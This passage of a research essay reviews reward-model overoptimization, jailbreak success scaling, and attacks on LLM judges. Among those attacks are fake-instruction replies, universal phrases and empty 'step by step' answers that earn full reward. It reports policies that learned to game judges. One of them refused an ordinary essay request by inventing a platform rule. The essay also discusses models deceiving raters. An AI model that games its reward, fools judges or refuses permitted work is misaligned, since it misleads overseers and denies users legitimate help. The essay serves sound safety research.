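It can't sink lower than that while the error is independent, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. Optimization can leave things worse than no optimization only if the errors tend to favor bad responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it does harm.

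Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the goal. When both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score changes the expected goal by

(variance of goal + covariance) / variance of proxy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi considered goals that vary more than the error, for which the ratio of the goal's covariance with the proxy to the proxy's variance is always positive. When the error varies more than the goal, this ratio can be negative, so optimization can do harm even if errors are normally distributed. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then the proxy has variance 2, and every point gained on it lowers the expected goal by 0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors go with poor outputs, and optimization drives the goal to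 its minimum.

To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a chat model, but less clearly so on random tokens. The smaller model was tested only on random tokens, and its scores also looked roughly normal. This suggests that heavy tails were not the problem in these models. Kwa and colleagues also thought that real errors are probably not independent of quality. That fits the extremal explanation, in which quality falls more because a search exploits systematic errors, such as a bias toward longer text, than because of bad luck among many draws.

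### How much data supports how much search

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget in nats.

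In their theory, a large pool of possible responses has gold rewards drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction *p* of the pool is relevant. Annotators compare *M* pairs, chosen without knowing which responses are good or which prompt will come up. The policy then uses the results to pick a relevant response. Two separate arguments bound how much better than average its choice can be.

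A policy that has not seen the comparisons chooses without regard to quality, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality, a policy within *K* nats of it has an average gain of at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, for any positive *t*. This limit is lowest when *t* is √(2*K*)/σ, where it equals σ√(2*K*). The average gain is therefore at most two standard deviations with 2 nats and at most four with 8 nats.

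The second limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. Choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average, because they contain no information about it. The best of *m* normal draws lies about σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), however large the KL budget. The smaller of the two limits applies.

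To show that a policy can come close to the upper limit on gain, Aouad and colleagues spend all *M* comparisons on one group of about √(2*M*) responses, comparing every pair. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response, or the best of a random few if its budget is small. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same holds when annotators make random mistakes, as long as better responses win more often.

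The KL budget should therefore grow like log(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. Best-of-*n* selection has a KL divergence of about log *n* − 1 nats, so *n* can grow in proportion to *M*. But going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. Since *p* is a theoretical quantity that nobody can determine from a dataset, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

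Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then found the value of *n* at which the average gold reward was highest. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Across all tested settings, including noisy labels and a reweighting of the samples that approximates reinforcement learning, √log *M* explained 94.7% to 99.2%.

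The results rule out fast growth with data more firmly than they establish the square root. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root did almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The two are hard to tell apart because log *M* only doubles over this range. The square root did better for the larger proxies.

The theory also limits how much gold reward can rise, but it doesn't explain why gold reward later falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, each response's proxy score is the best estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that estimate harder can't lower the expected gold reward, even when data is scarce. A fall therefore requires a reward model that scores some responses higher than its data justify. More data helps, and so would a reward model that scored unfamiliar responses more conservatively.

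### Success against the number of tries

For repeated-sampling attacks, Hughes and colleagues fitted the law −log(success rate) = *aN*^−*b*, where *N* is the number of tries. Their success rates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000, which imply a *b* of about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, the success rate would reach about 93% at a million tries. For text attacks, they used the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts tended to be too low where the final rate was high.

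A power law is surprisingly slow. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if a single request has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding on each try, its failure rate after *N* tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. They confirmed this for individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues. The overall rate falls more slowly because it averages over easy and hard requests.

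Suppose half of the requests have a 0.01 chance of success per try and the other half have a 0.0001 chance. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every request had the average chance instead.

| Tries | Easy half | Hard half | All requests | Every request at 0.00505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
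| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After a thousand tries, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests, and further progress depends on the hard ones. With many levels of difficulty instead of two, the attacker works through one level after another, and the average success rate rises slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* when the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), and that, under mild conditions, no other density near zero produces this power law. When *b* is below 1, the density increases as *p* approaches 0, so very hard requests are common. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law because the attack succeeded on every request within its budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

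Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the chance of success varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *N* tries then falls as *N*^−*b* for large *N*, where *b* is the distribution's first parameter. This agrees with the law of Hughes and colleagues when success is common, because −log(success rate) is then close to the failure rate. To forecast the failure rate after *N* tries, they estimate *b* from a small number of tries and multiply the failure rate observed after *n* tries by (*n*/*N*)^*b*. If an attack fails on 60% of requests after 100 tries and *b* is 0.3, it should fail on about 30% after 1,000.

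This method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random variations of Hughes and colleagues did worse than another attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

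Two later accounts dispute whether the power law lasts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied repeated sampling with an adversarial string added to the request. They give the failure rate after *k* tries as

*C* × *k*^−ν × *e*^−μ*k*.

The last factor depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and a power law remains. If the added string gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1% per try, the last factor is about 0.00004 after 1,000 tries. In the experiments, adding the string produced this faster decline for the small Llama-3.2-3B, but the decline still followed a power law for a stronger model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5.

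Biroli instead attributes such a crossover to the size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on nearly everything else, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the number of requests, which falls exponentially with more tries. The invented example above behaves the same way, because beyond 10,000 tries only the hard half matters, and every request in it has the same *p*. Biroli tested the explanation on random subsets of 400 harmful requests. The exponential decline began later for larger subsets, as expected if the test set's finite size causes it.

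Before that point Biroli found no stable power law either. The local exponent, the steepness of the failure curve on logarithmic axes, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli's model explains this rise by treating the log of the success chance as roughly normally distributed across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, so the exponent keeps growing. Fitted to at most 100 tries per request on two small Qwen models, Biroli's model predicted failure rates up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. A rising exponent may also explain why some forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low.

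The two accounts agree on the mathematics but disagree about what causes the exponential decline. Biroli shows that a small test set is enough to produce it. But Biroli's attacks used random noise and random character changes, and Biroli's model does not cover the optimized strings that Halder and colleagues studied. An optimized string could well raise the minimum success chance, as they propose. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiment with many more requests would help to decide, because only a decline caused by the test set should shift to larger budgets. A fixed power law extrapolated from a hundred tries will probably understate the success rate at ten thousand. The absolute rates also include the grader's false positives.

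### Converting tries to nats

None of these papers converts an attacker's tries into the unit used for reward models. The conversion below needs only the definition of KL divergence.

Suppose each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the attacker stops at the first success. The final output is then always a success, and each successful output is 1/*p* times as likely to be the final one as it was to appear on a single try. The log of this ratio is −log *p* for every possible final output, so its average is also −log *p*. Sampling until success therefore shifts the output distribution by −log *p* nats, which is 6.9 nats for *p* = 0.001 and 9.2 nats for *p* = 0.0001.

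No other method of guaranteeing success can move the distribution by less, because any output distribution that contains only successes has a KL divergence of at least −log *p* from the original. The bound also applies to training. If a policy comes to give a once-rare flawed response to a prompt every time, its output distribution on that prompt must have moved at least that far. Both searches can therefore be measured in the same unit, by how much more common each makes an output.

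Limiting the number of tries reduces the optimization applied. With *p* = 0.001 and a budget of 1,000, some attacks still fail, and the distribution of final outputs moves by about 3.7 nats. The best-of-*n* formula gives 5.9 for the same number of draws. The two differ because the formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. It is close to exact when the responses are so varied that few repeat and no two have the same score. They give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the system draws, while the formula's value grows without limit. A jailbreak grader that answers only yes or no has the same effect, so more tries add almost nothing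 to the divergence once success is nearly certain.

The conversion has limited use because it starts from the attack's own distribution of outputs and takes *p* as given. If rewording a prompt raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in a hundred, the optimization still needed falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6. A count of tries leaves out the 9.2 nats that the wording contributed.

The omission is very large for optimized text. Kwa and colleagues used a model's gradients to search for text that an open reward model, Starling 7B, would score highly. The highest-scoring text they found has a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat version of Llama 2. A policy that started as that model and always wrote this text would have moved about 1,340 nats, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000 samples. Writing it 1% of the time would move the policy 13 nats and raise the average reward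 by less than 0.03. An outsider who can submit text to a judge does not have to move a policy at all.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much optimization training applies. The bound of −log *p* is a minimum, and reinforcement learning usually produces far more divergence than that. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL divergence, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without improving it, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. A jailbreak search whose grader gives only a verdict has no such score to plot.

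Computing effort is another possible measure. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) treats four kinds of jailbreak search as optimization under a compute budget and compares them by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Training could be measured the same way, but a unit of effort has different effects in a search that learns from its successes and one that doesn't. Independent sampling has the same chance of success on the thousandth try as on the first, while training makes rewarded responses more likely, so its chance of success grows. If a response started with a one-in-a-thousand chance and each training step doubled its odds, its chance would be about even after ten steps.

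Even with a perfect unit, the second half of premise 3 would still have a problem, because the two literatures measure different outcomes. The gold reward is an average over the responses that the search selects. Best-of-*n* selection keeps only one response, so a good response can lose to a worse one with a higher proxy score, as the sponge did to the tornado. An attack success rate measures whether any try has worked so far, so later failures can't lower it. If Gao and colleagues had counted a question as solved once any of the *n* responses was good, their curves would not have fallen either.

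The reverse comparison would track how harmful an attacker's highest-scoring reply really is as the search continues. That harm could fall if the grader makes mistakes. The average gold reward may still be rising when the judge first rewards a hack, and training can amplify a single rewarded response. A developer who wants an early warning should therefore also use the attack-style measure, checking whether any response so far has earned reward it did not deserve.

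## Reward models and judges attacked by search and by training

Premise 4 is that two searches against the same target find the same errors. Reward models and LLM judges allow a direct test of this because they can be the target of both kinds of search. Outsiders look for text that a judge overrates, and policies find such text while training against the judge. If premise 4 is right, both searches should find similar text, and a judge that withstands one should withstand the other.

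### Deliberate attacks on judges

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a phrase that would raise the score of any text that ended with it. They built the phrase one word at a time, each time trying every word in an English word list and keeping the one that most raised a judge's average score. The judge was FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, and the search used only 40 summaries or 24 chat replies. On new summaries, a four-word phrase raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. On new chat replies, another raised it from 2.93 to 4.63.

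The same method was much less effective when the judge compared two texts and chose the better one. The average chance that a summary would win rose from 50.0% to 51.3%, and the most successful of the four phrases for comparisons reached only 57.1%. Raina and colleagues suggested that a phrase for comparisons is harder to find because it has to work whatever the other text is like. They recommended comparisons as a defense, even though they require more calls to the judge. Scoring 16 summaries takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

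They also tried the scoring phrases on Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 without further search. The phrases worked well on nearly all of these judges when the task was to rate how well a chat reply continued the conversation, but less well when a stronger judge rated overall quality. Shorter phrases sometimes fooled GPT-3.5 more than longer ones, perhaps because the longer ones fitted quirks of FlanT5-xl.

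These judges are now several generations old, and the recommendation to use comparisons did not hold up for long. Later the same year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model", which returns the same text whatever the instruction, on three popular benchmarks. In one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant replies that contained self-praise or a request to be chosen won less than 1% of the time. A constant reply formatted to look like part of the judge's prompt, with a fake instruction and fake answers, won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's adjustment for length.

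The researchers then added a prefix and improved it by random search on a separate, public set of instructions. This raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. The constant reply also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another comparison-based benchmark, where the best verified model scored 82.6. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each reply out of 10, it scored 9.55, against a previous best of 8.96. Comparing texts evidently gives little protection when one of them can change how the judge interprets the comparison.

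Comparing responses directly can also be more vulnerable than scoring them separately when the manipulation is much milder. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open models as judges and recorded which of two responses each preferred. They had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the responses directly, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

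The two results are compatible. A meaningless phrase has to make a response win against every kind of alternative, while a confident tone only has to tip the choice between similar responses, and direct comparison magnifies small differences. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well, the judges gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. A policy in training can easily vary its tone, so direct comparisons may be a riskier source of rewards than separate scores, even if they resist meaningless phrases better.

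Newer judges are still vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) evaluated ten judge models and found no model family robust throughout. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. It also describes an attack on a commercial judge from Alibaba that had withstood conventional attacks. Optimized text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised the judge's average scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

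In October 2026, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that judges were still vulnerable to injected text. Attacks through the system prompt, which holds the judge's standing instructions, worked considerably better than attacks through the content submitted for judging. A policy in training can use only the weaker attack, because it writes only the response being judged.

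### A hack that came from training

One of Zhao and colleagues' training runs collapsed into a hack that no attacker had designed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with a small KL penalty. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. When given 5,000 other questions after training, the smaller model replied "Thought Process:" to 94% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies.

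To test how widely such replies worked, the researchers submitted each of ten as the answer to every question in five sets, which ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning. Four of the replies were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including translations of "Solution" into three languages. The table gives false-positive rates for eight of the twelve judges they tested.

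| Judge | Average over replies and question sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A phrase that one policy learned by training against one judge also fooled judges from several developers, but the rate depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Thought process:" on 2.6% of the arithmetic problems and 34.4% of the competition problems.

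Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, paying little attention to the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree.

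Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. On arithmetic, this raised the rate to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 12.8% to 87.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On two of the other question sets, it considerably lowered the rate for the larger model.

The researchers also used the hack from training as the starting point for a deliberate search. They collected about 1.5 million short sentences and single words and looked for those closest in meaning to three of the openers. They tried six of these on GPT-4o, which accepted them for between 4.8% and 50.0% of the arithmetic problems. Training and deliberate search did find similar hacks here, but not independently.

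To repair the judge, the researchers took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples for judges. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each question, kept only the first sentence, and labeled it as a wrong answer. A typical first sentence says what the solution will do without solving any of the problem. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original and new examples together to produce Master-RM-7B. The repaired judge almost never accepted the ten test replies, even though none of them appeared in the new examples. It agreed with human graders as often as GPT-4o did, so it had not simply become stricter with all answers.

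Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, however. Multi-sub RM, trained from the same model on the 160,000 examples without the additions, cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The additions mattered most in the worst cases. On general reasoning, Multi-sub RM accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Master-RM-7B. Even a 2% rate can matter once training amplifies it. These tests also used a fixed list of replies, and a new policy trained against the repaired judge could search for replies outside that list.

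### The same reward models under both searches

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made the closest comparison so far by running both searches on the same scorers. They studied three *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B). The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen-7B learned to locate the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

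The deliberate search looked for a string of tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. Tokens are discrete and cannot be changed gradually, so the researchers began with a blend of the whole vocabulary at each position and adjusted it by following the reward model's gradient. Over 1,000 rounds, a growing penalty on mixed blends pushed each position toward a single token. They optimized the string on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on eight from 2025.

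For the other search, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems using GRPO, with the process reward model as the only source of reward. They did this with Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B but not Skywork-7B.

| Reward model | Score on 2025 solutions | Same solutions with 100 optimized tokens | Reward reached in policy training | Accuracy in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 | above 0.8 | never above about 4% |
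| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 | not trained | not trained |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

Skywork-1.5B failed under both searches. The optimized strings consisted largely of connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and formatting. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Tiwari and colleagues take both results to suggest that the scorer rewards the look of mathematical reasoning. The region of high reward around the optimized strings was about 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens, so a string could change slightly and still score highly. A policy is more likely to find a broad weakness like this than one that requires an exact string.

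Qwen-7B is the important case for premise 4 because the token search failed but policy training succeeded. On the eight solutions used for the search, the average reward fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with 100 optimized ones. Inserting text apparently lowered the reward more than optimizing the tokens could raise it. In policy training, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, by which point the policy was answering every problem with the single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

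Using the lowest step score as the reward explains how one design could produce both results. Suppose the steps of a flawed solution score 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.9. The reward is 0.1, and adding a step that scores 1.0 doesn't change it. To increase the reward, the added tokens must raise the bad step's score without lowering the score of any other step. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the search failed because raising one score tends to lower another. When only the last step counts, the search has to raise only one score.

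A policy can avoid the bad step by leaving it out. If each step of an honest attempt at a hard problem has an 80% chance of being error-free, ten steps will all be error-free only about 11% of the time. A single sentence that makes no mathematical claim has nothing to mark wrong, so its lowest score is high. Under this rule, each added step is another chance to lose reward, so a policy that rarely solves the problem does best by writing almost nothing.

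The token search could not have found this hack because it could only add to the flawed solution. An attacker free to replace the whole solution might have found the empty sentence by hand within minutes. The relevant difference between the two searches is what they could change, not how they searched or who was searching.

The comparison also doesn't establish that taking the minimum made Qwen-7B resistant to the tokens. Skywork-7B uses the last step's score and resisted almost as well, so size or training may account for some of Qwen-7B's resistance. The researchers also put the tokens in different places, after the solution for Skywork-7B and before it for Qwen-7B. Testing one model with both scoring rules would separate the effect of the scoring rule from these other differences.

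In a different experiment, Tiwari and colleagues examined what the policy had learned from Skywork-1.5B. They had another model reword the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the reworded versions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, and they attribute this 43% of the gain to style.

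That figure measures only the part of the gain that depended on wording, so it understates how much was undeserved. The other 57% remained after rewording, but most of it was probably undeserved too, because almost none of the policy's solutions to its training problems were correct.

Before either search, the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, which changed the average score of the two 7B models by no more than 0.02. Style mattered more once a policy had optimized it, at least for the smaller Skywork model, so the rewording test alone would have understated how much style can affect a process reward model. Another early test hinted at Qwen-7B's weakness. Deleting the question lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, so it was checking steps for errors, and its scores depended little on whether those steps answered the question.

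These results come from a small study, which used eight solutions for the search and eight for the test, too few to estimate how often an optimized string works. The policy was also far too weak for its problems, and Lyu and colleagues saw hacking only on hard ones. A stronger policy, or easier problems, would have given honest solutions a chance to compete. The study shows that the two searches can produce different results, but not how often they do.

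### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a gold reward as in the scaling-law experiments. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these scores. Some learned to give the score directly, while others first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

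Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason overoptimized. The small judge's scores rose to the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores kept rising. The gold judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Judging by the gold reward alone, the training looked successful. When the researchers read the outputs of one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had learned to refuse. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it replied that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the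 refusal a 9.

The gold judge's instructions already warned it to look for responses written to win a high score, and the researchers' attempts to strengthen those instructions did not help. The outputs also worked in a quite different setting, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy won 89.6% of the time, placing it above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It won only 39.1% of the time on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

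A second policy was trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. Its win rate was 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. The policy extended the user's instruction with requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements and marked the other response down for missing them. The comparison format had protected FlanT5-xl in 2024, but here it produced the more successful of the two cheats.

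Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so the results don't show how another developer's judge would score these outputs. The outputs also came from policies based on Llama. Policies trained from two Qwen models against the same kind of judge scored lower on the benchmark.

Policies seem to have scored well with the gold judge because the judges used to train them had copied its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without that reasoning to copy, the policies fooled only the small judge, and the gold reward fell as before. Overall agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one non-reasoning judge given grading guidelines from the gold judge reached 89.7, and its policies overoptimized. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had copied the reasoning reached 89.3, and its policies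 scored well with the gold judge. A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like another also learns to make the same mistakes, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy also learns to exploit the original.

If so, the same thing could happen outside the laboratory whenever a developer trains a policy with one judge and checks it with a closely related one. The developer would see improvement and miss the hack. Raina and colleagues deliberately relied on a similar effect when they developed a phrase using a small judge and then used it on others, whereas the effect in this study was unintended.

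### When the two searches agree

The strongest support for premise 4 comes from comparing these policies with the null model. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues designed a reply containing a fake instruction that looked like part of the judge's form. By 2026 a policy that, as far as anyone knows, had no exposure to their work was producing made-up instructions for a newer judge. Both exploited the judge's difficulty in distinguishing the text it was grading from its instructions. This flaw is general enough to affect many judges and take many forms, so an attacker and a policy can both find it without producing the same words.

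Search and training overlap much less on narrower flaws, since a policy would almost never write the strings that gradient attacks produce. *AdvJudge-Zero* limits a deliberate search to likely text to make it more like training. It explores replies that are probable under the judge, which is itself a language model, and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from No to Yes. The method needs neither gradients nor a list of known phrases, and the replies it finds also work on a reward model with 70 billion parameters. But text that is probable under the judge may not be probable under the policy.

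Promises to solve the problem "step by step" turned up in two of the training runs, even though different research groups trained the policies and used different kinds of judge. Zhao and colleagues used a judge that compares answers with a reference, while Qwen-7B checks steps for errors. The policies' own habits may explain the overlap. Both policies came from the Qwen2.5 family and may well have opened many honest solutions this way. If so, the opener was common from the start of training, and each policy only had to learn to stop after it.

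This suggests that a test of a judge before training should give the attacker the same freedom as the policy. The attacker should be able to replace the whole response, even with something very short, and the test should count ordinary openers as attacks. Checking a few dozen empty replies takes little effort and would probably have exposed the weaknesses in both Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-7B. It would not have caught the invented policies, which the Llama policy took hundreds of steps to develop. A failed test gives the developer something to repair. Passing is weaker evidence, since Qwen-7B withstood 1,000 rounds of gradient search and then gave full marks to an empty sentence within 100 steps of training.

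## Whether a policy in training is an adversary

Premise 2 is that any search that maximizes a score will reach the score's errors, whoever runs it. That would be true of an adversary in the strict sense, meaning a search for the worst error wherever it lies. A person attacking a judge comes close to this, because they can submit any text, including text no language model would write, and can reuse an exploit someone else has published.

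Training draws on a narrower range of responses than an adversary can. The average push on a response is roughly its probability times its advantage, so a response that the policy never writes gets no direct push, however highly the judge would score it. Suppose a judge always accepts some odd string, but the policy writes it only once in a billion responses. At 256 responses per step, the string would appear about once in four million steps.

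The range of responses a policy is likely to produce changes during training. All its responses depend on the same weights, so making one more likely also affects similar ones, and a response that was too unlikely to be sampled at the start may be sampled later. How closely training resembles an adversary depends on how far and how fast this range changes.

### FAR.AI's argument and its critics

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that alignment plans will fail if the main system exploits its helper, and that the main system probably will. The argument depends on the helper having serious errors. FAR.AI's researchers knew of no machine learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that this problem will be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it will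 be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it will never be solved.

The argument also depends on the main system having both an incentive and the ability to exploit those errors. Reinforcement learning on a helper's score provides the incentive, because it rewards whatever raises that score. As for ability, the paper points out that the algorithms that fool neural networks are often much simpler than the networks. FAR.AI trained an opponent from random weights that was beating KataGo decisively after 0.3% of the training time KataGo had needed. Against a hardened version of KataGo, this took 6%. Reward models can also be fooled into giving high scores to gibberish.

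The opponent in the Go result learned by playing, much as a policy does, and still found a gross error in a superhuman program's play. But as a beginner it had almost no chance of beating the program by playing well, so an exploit was probably the only way it could earn a reward. A policy that can often do its task honestly can earn reward without an exploit.

Finally, the argument holds only if the exploit survives any attempt to correct it. People can rate new responses during training and use the ratings to repair the reward model. FAR.AI's paper says this helps, but that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or learn to deceive the raters.

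Critics of the argument think this last step is its weak point. They say a reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible input. If the policy finds a flaw, responses that exploit it appear in the next batch that people rate, the reward model is trained on those ratings to score such responses lower, and training continues. Each round of ratings allows a little more optimization. On this view, a fragile reward model makes the method more expensive, because it needs more ratings, but not unsafe. A policy that has hacked its reward is also a bad product, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it.

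The answer to the critics is that correcting the reward model could take an enormous number of ratings. Suppose its errors depend on 20 yes-or-no features of a response. If the reward model learns about each feature separately, 20 well-chosen corrections might be enough. If every combination of features needs its own correction, it takes about a million. Adversarial training has made models more robust but still leaves them vulnerable, and it is hard to see why corrections made as a by-product of ordinary training would do better. It would be safer to restore an earlier copy of the policy after each correction, so that it doesn't keep what it learned from undeserved rewards, but that would probably take even more ratings.

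The critics' reply also depends on people recognizing flaws, which they can't always do when a response is long or technical. If they miss a flaw, new ratings reinforce the hack. The experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates how this could happen, with a gold judge in place of the human rater. The judge gave top marks to a refusal based on an invented rule, so asking it for new ratings would only have reinforced such refusals. Defenders of ordinary RLHF accept that people must be hard to fool, but treat this as a separate problem from the robustness of the reward model. A reward model could in principle learn to flag responses it can't judge and leave them to people with better tools, but recognizing those responses is itself an unsolved problem.

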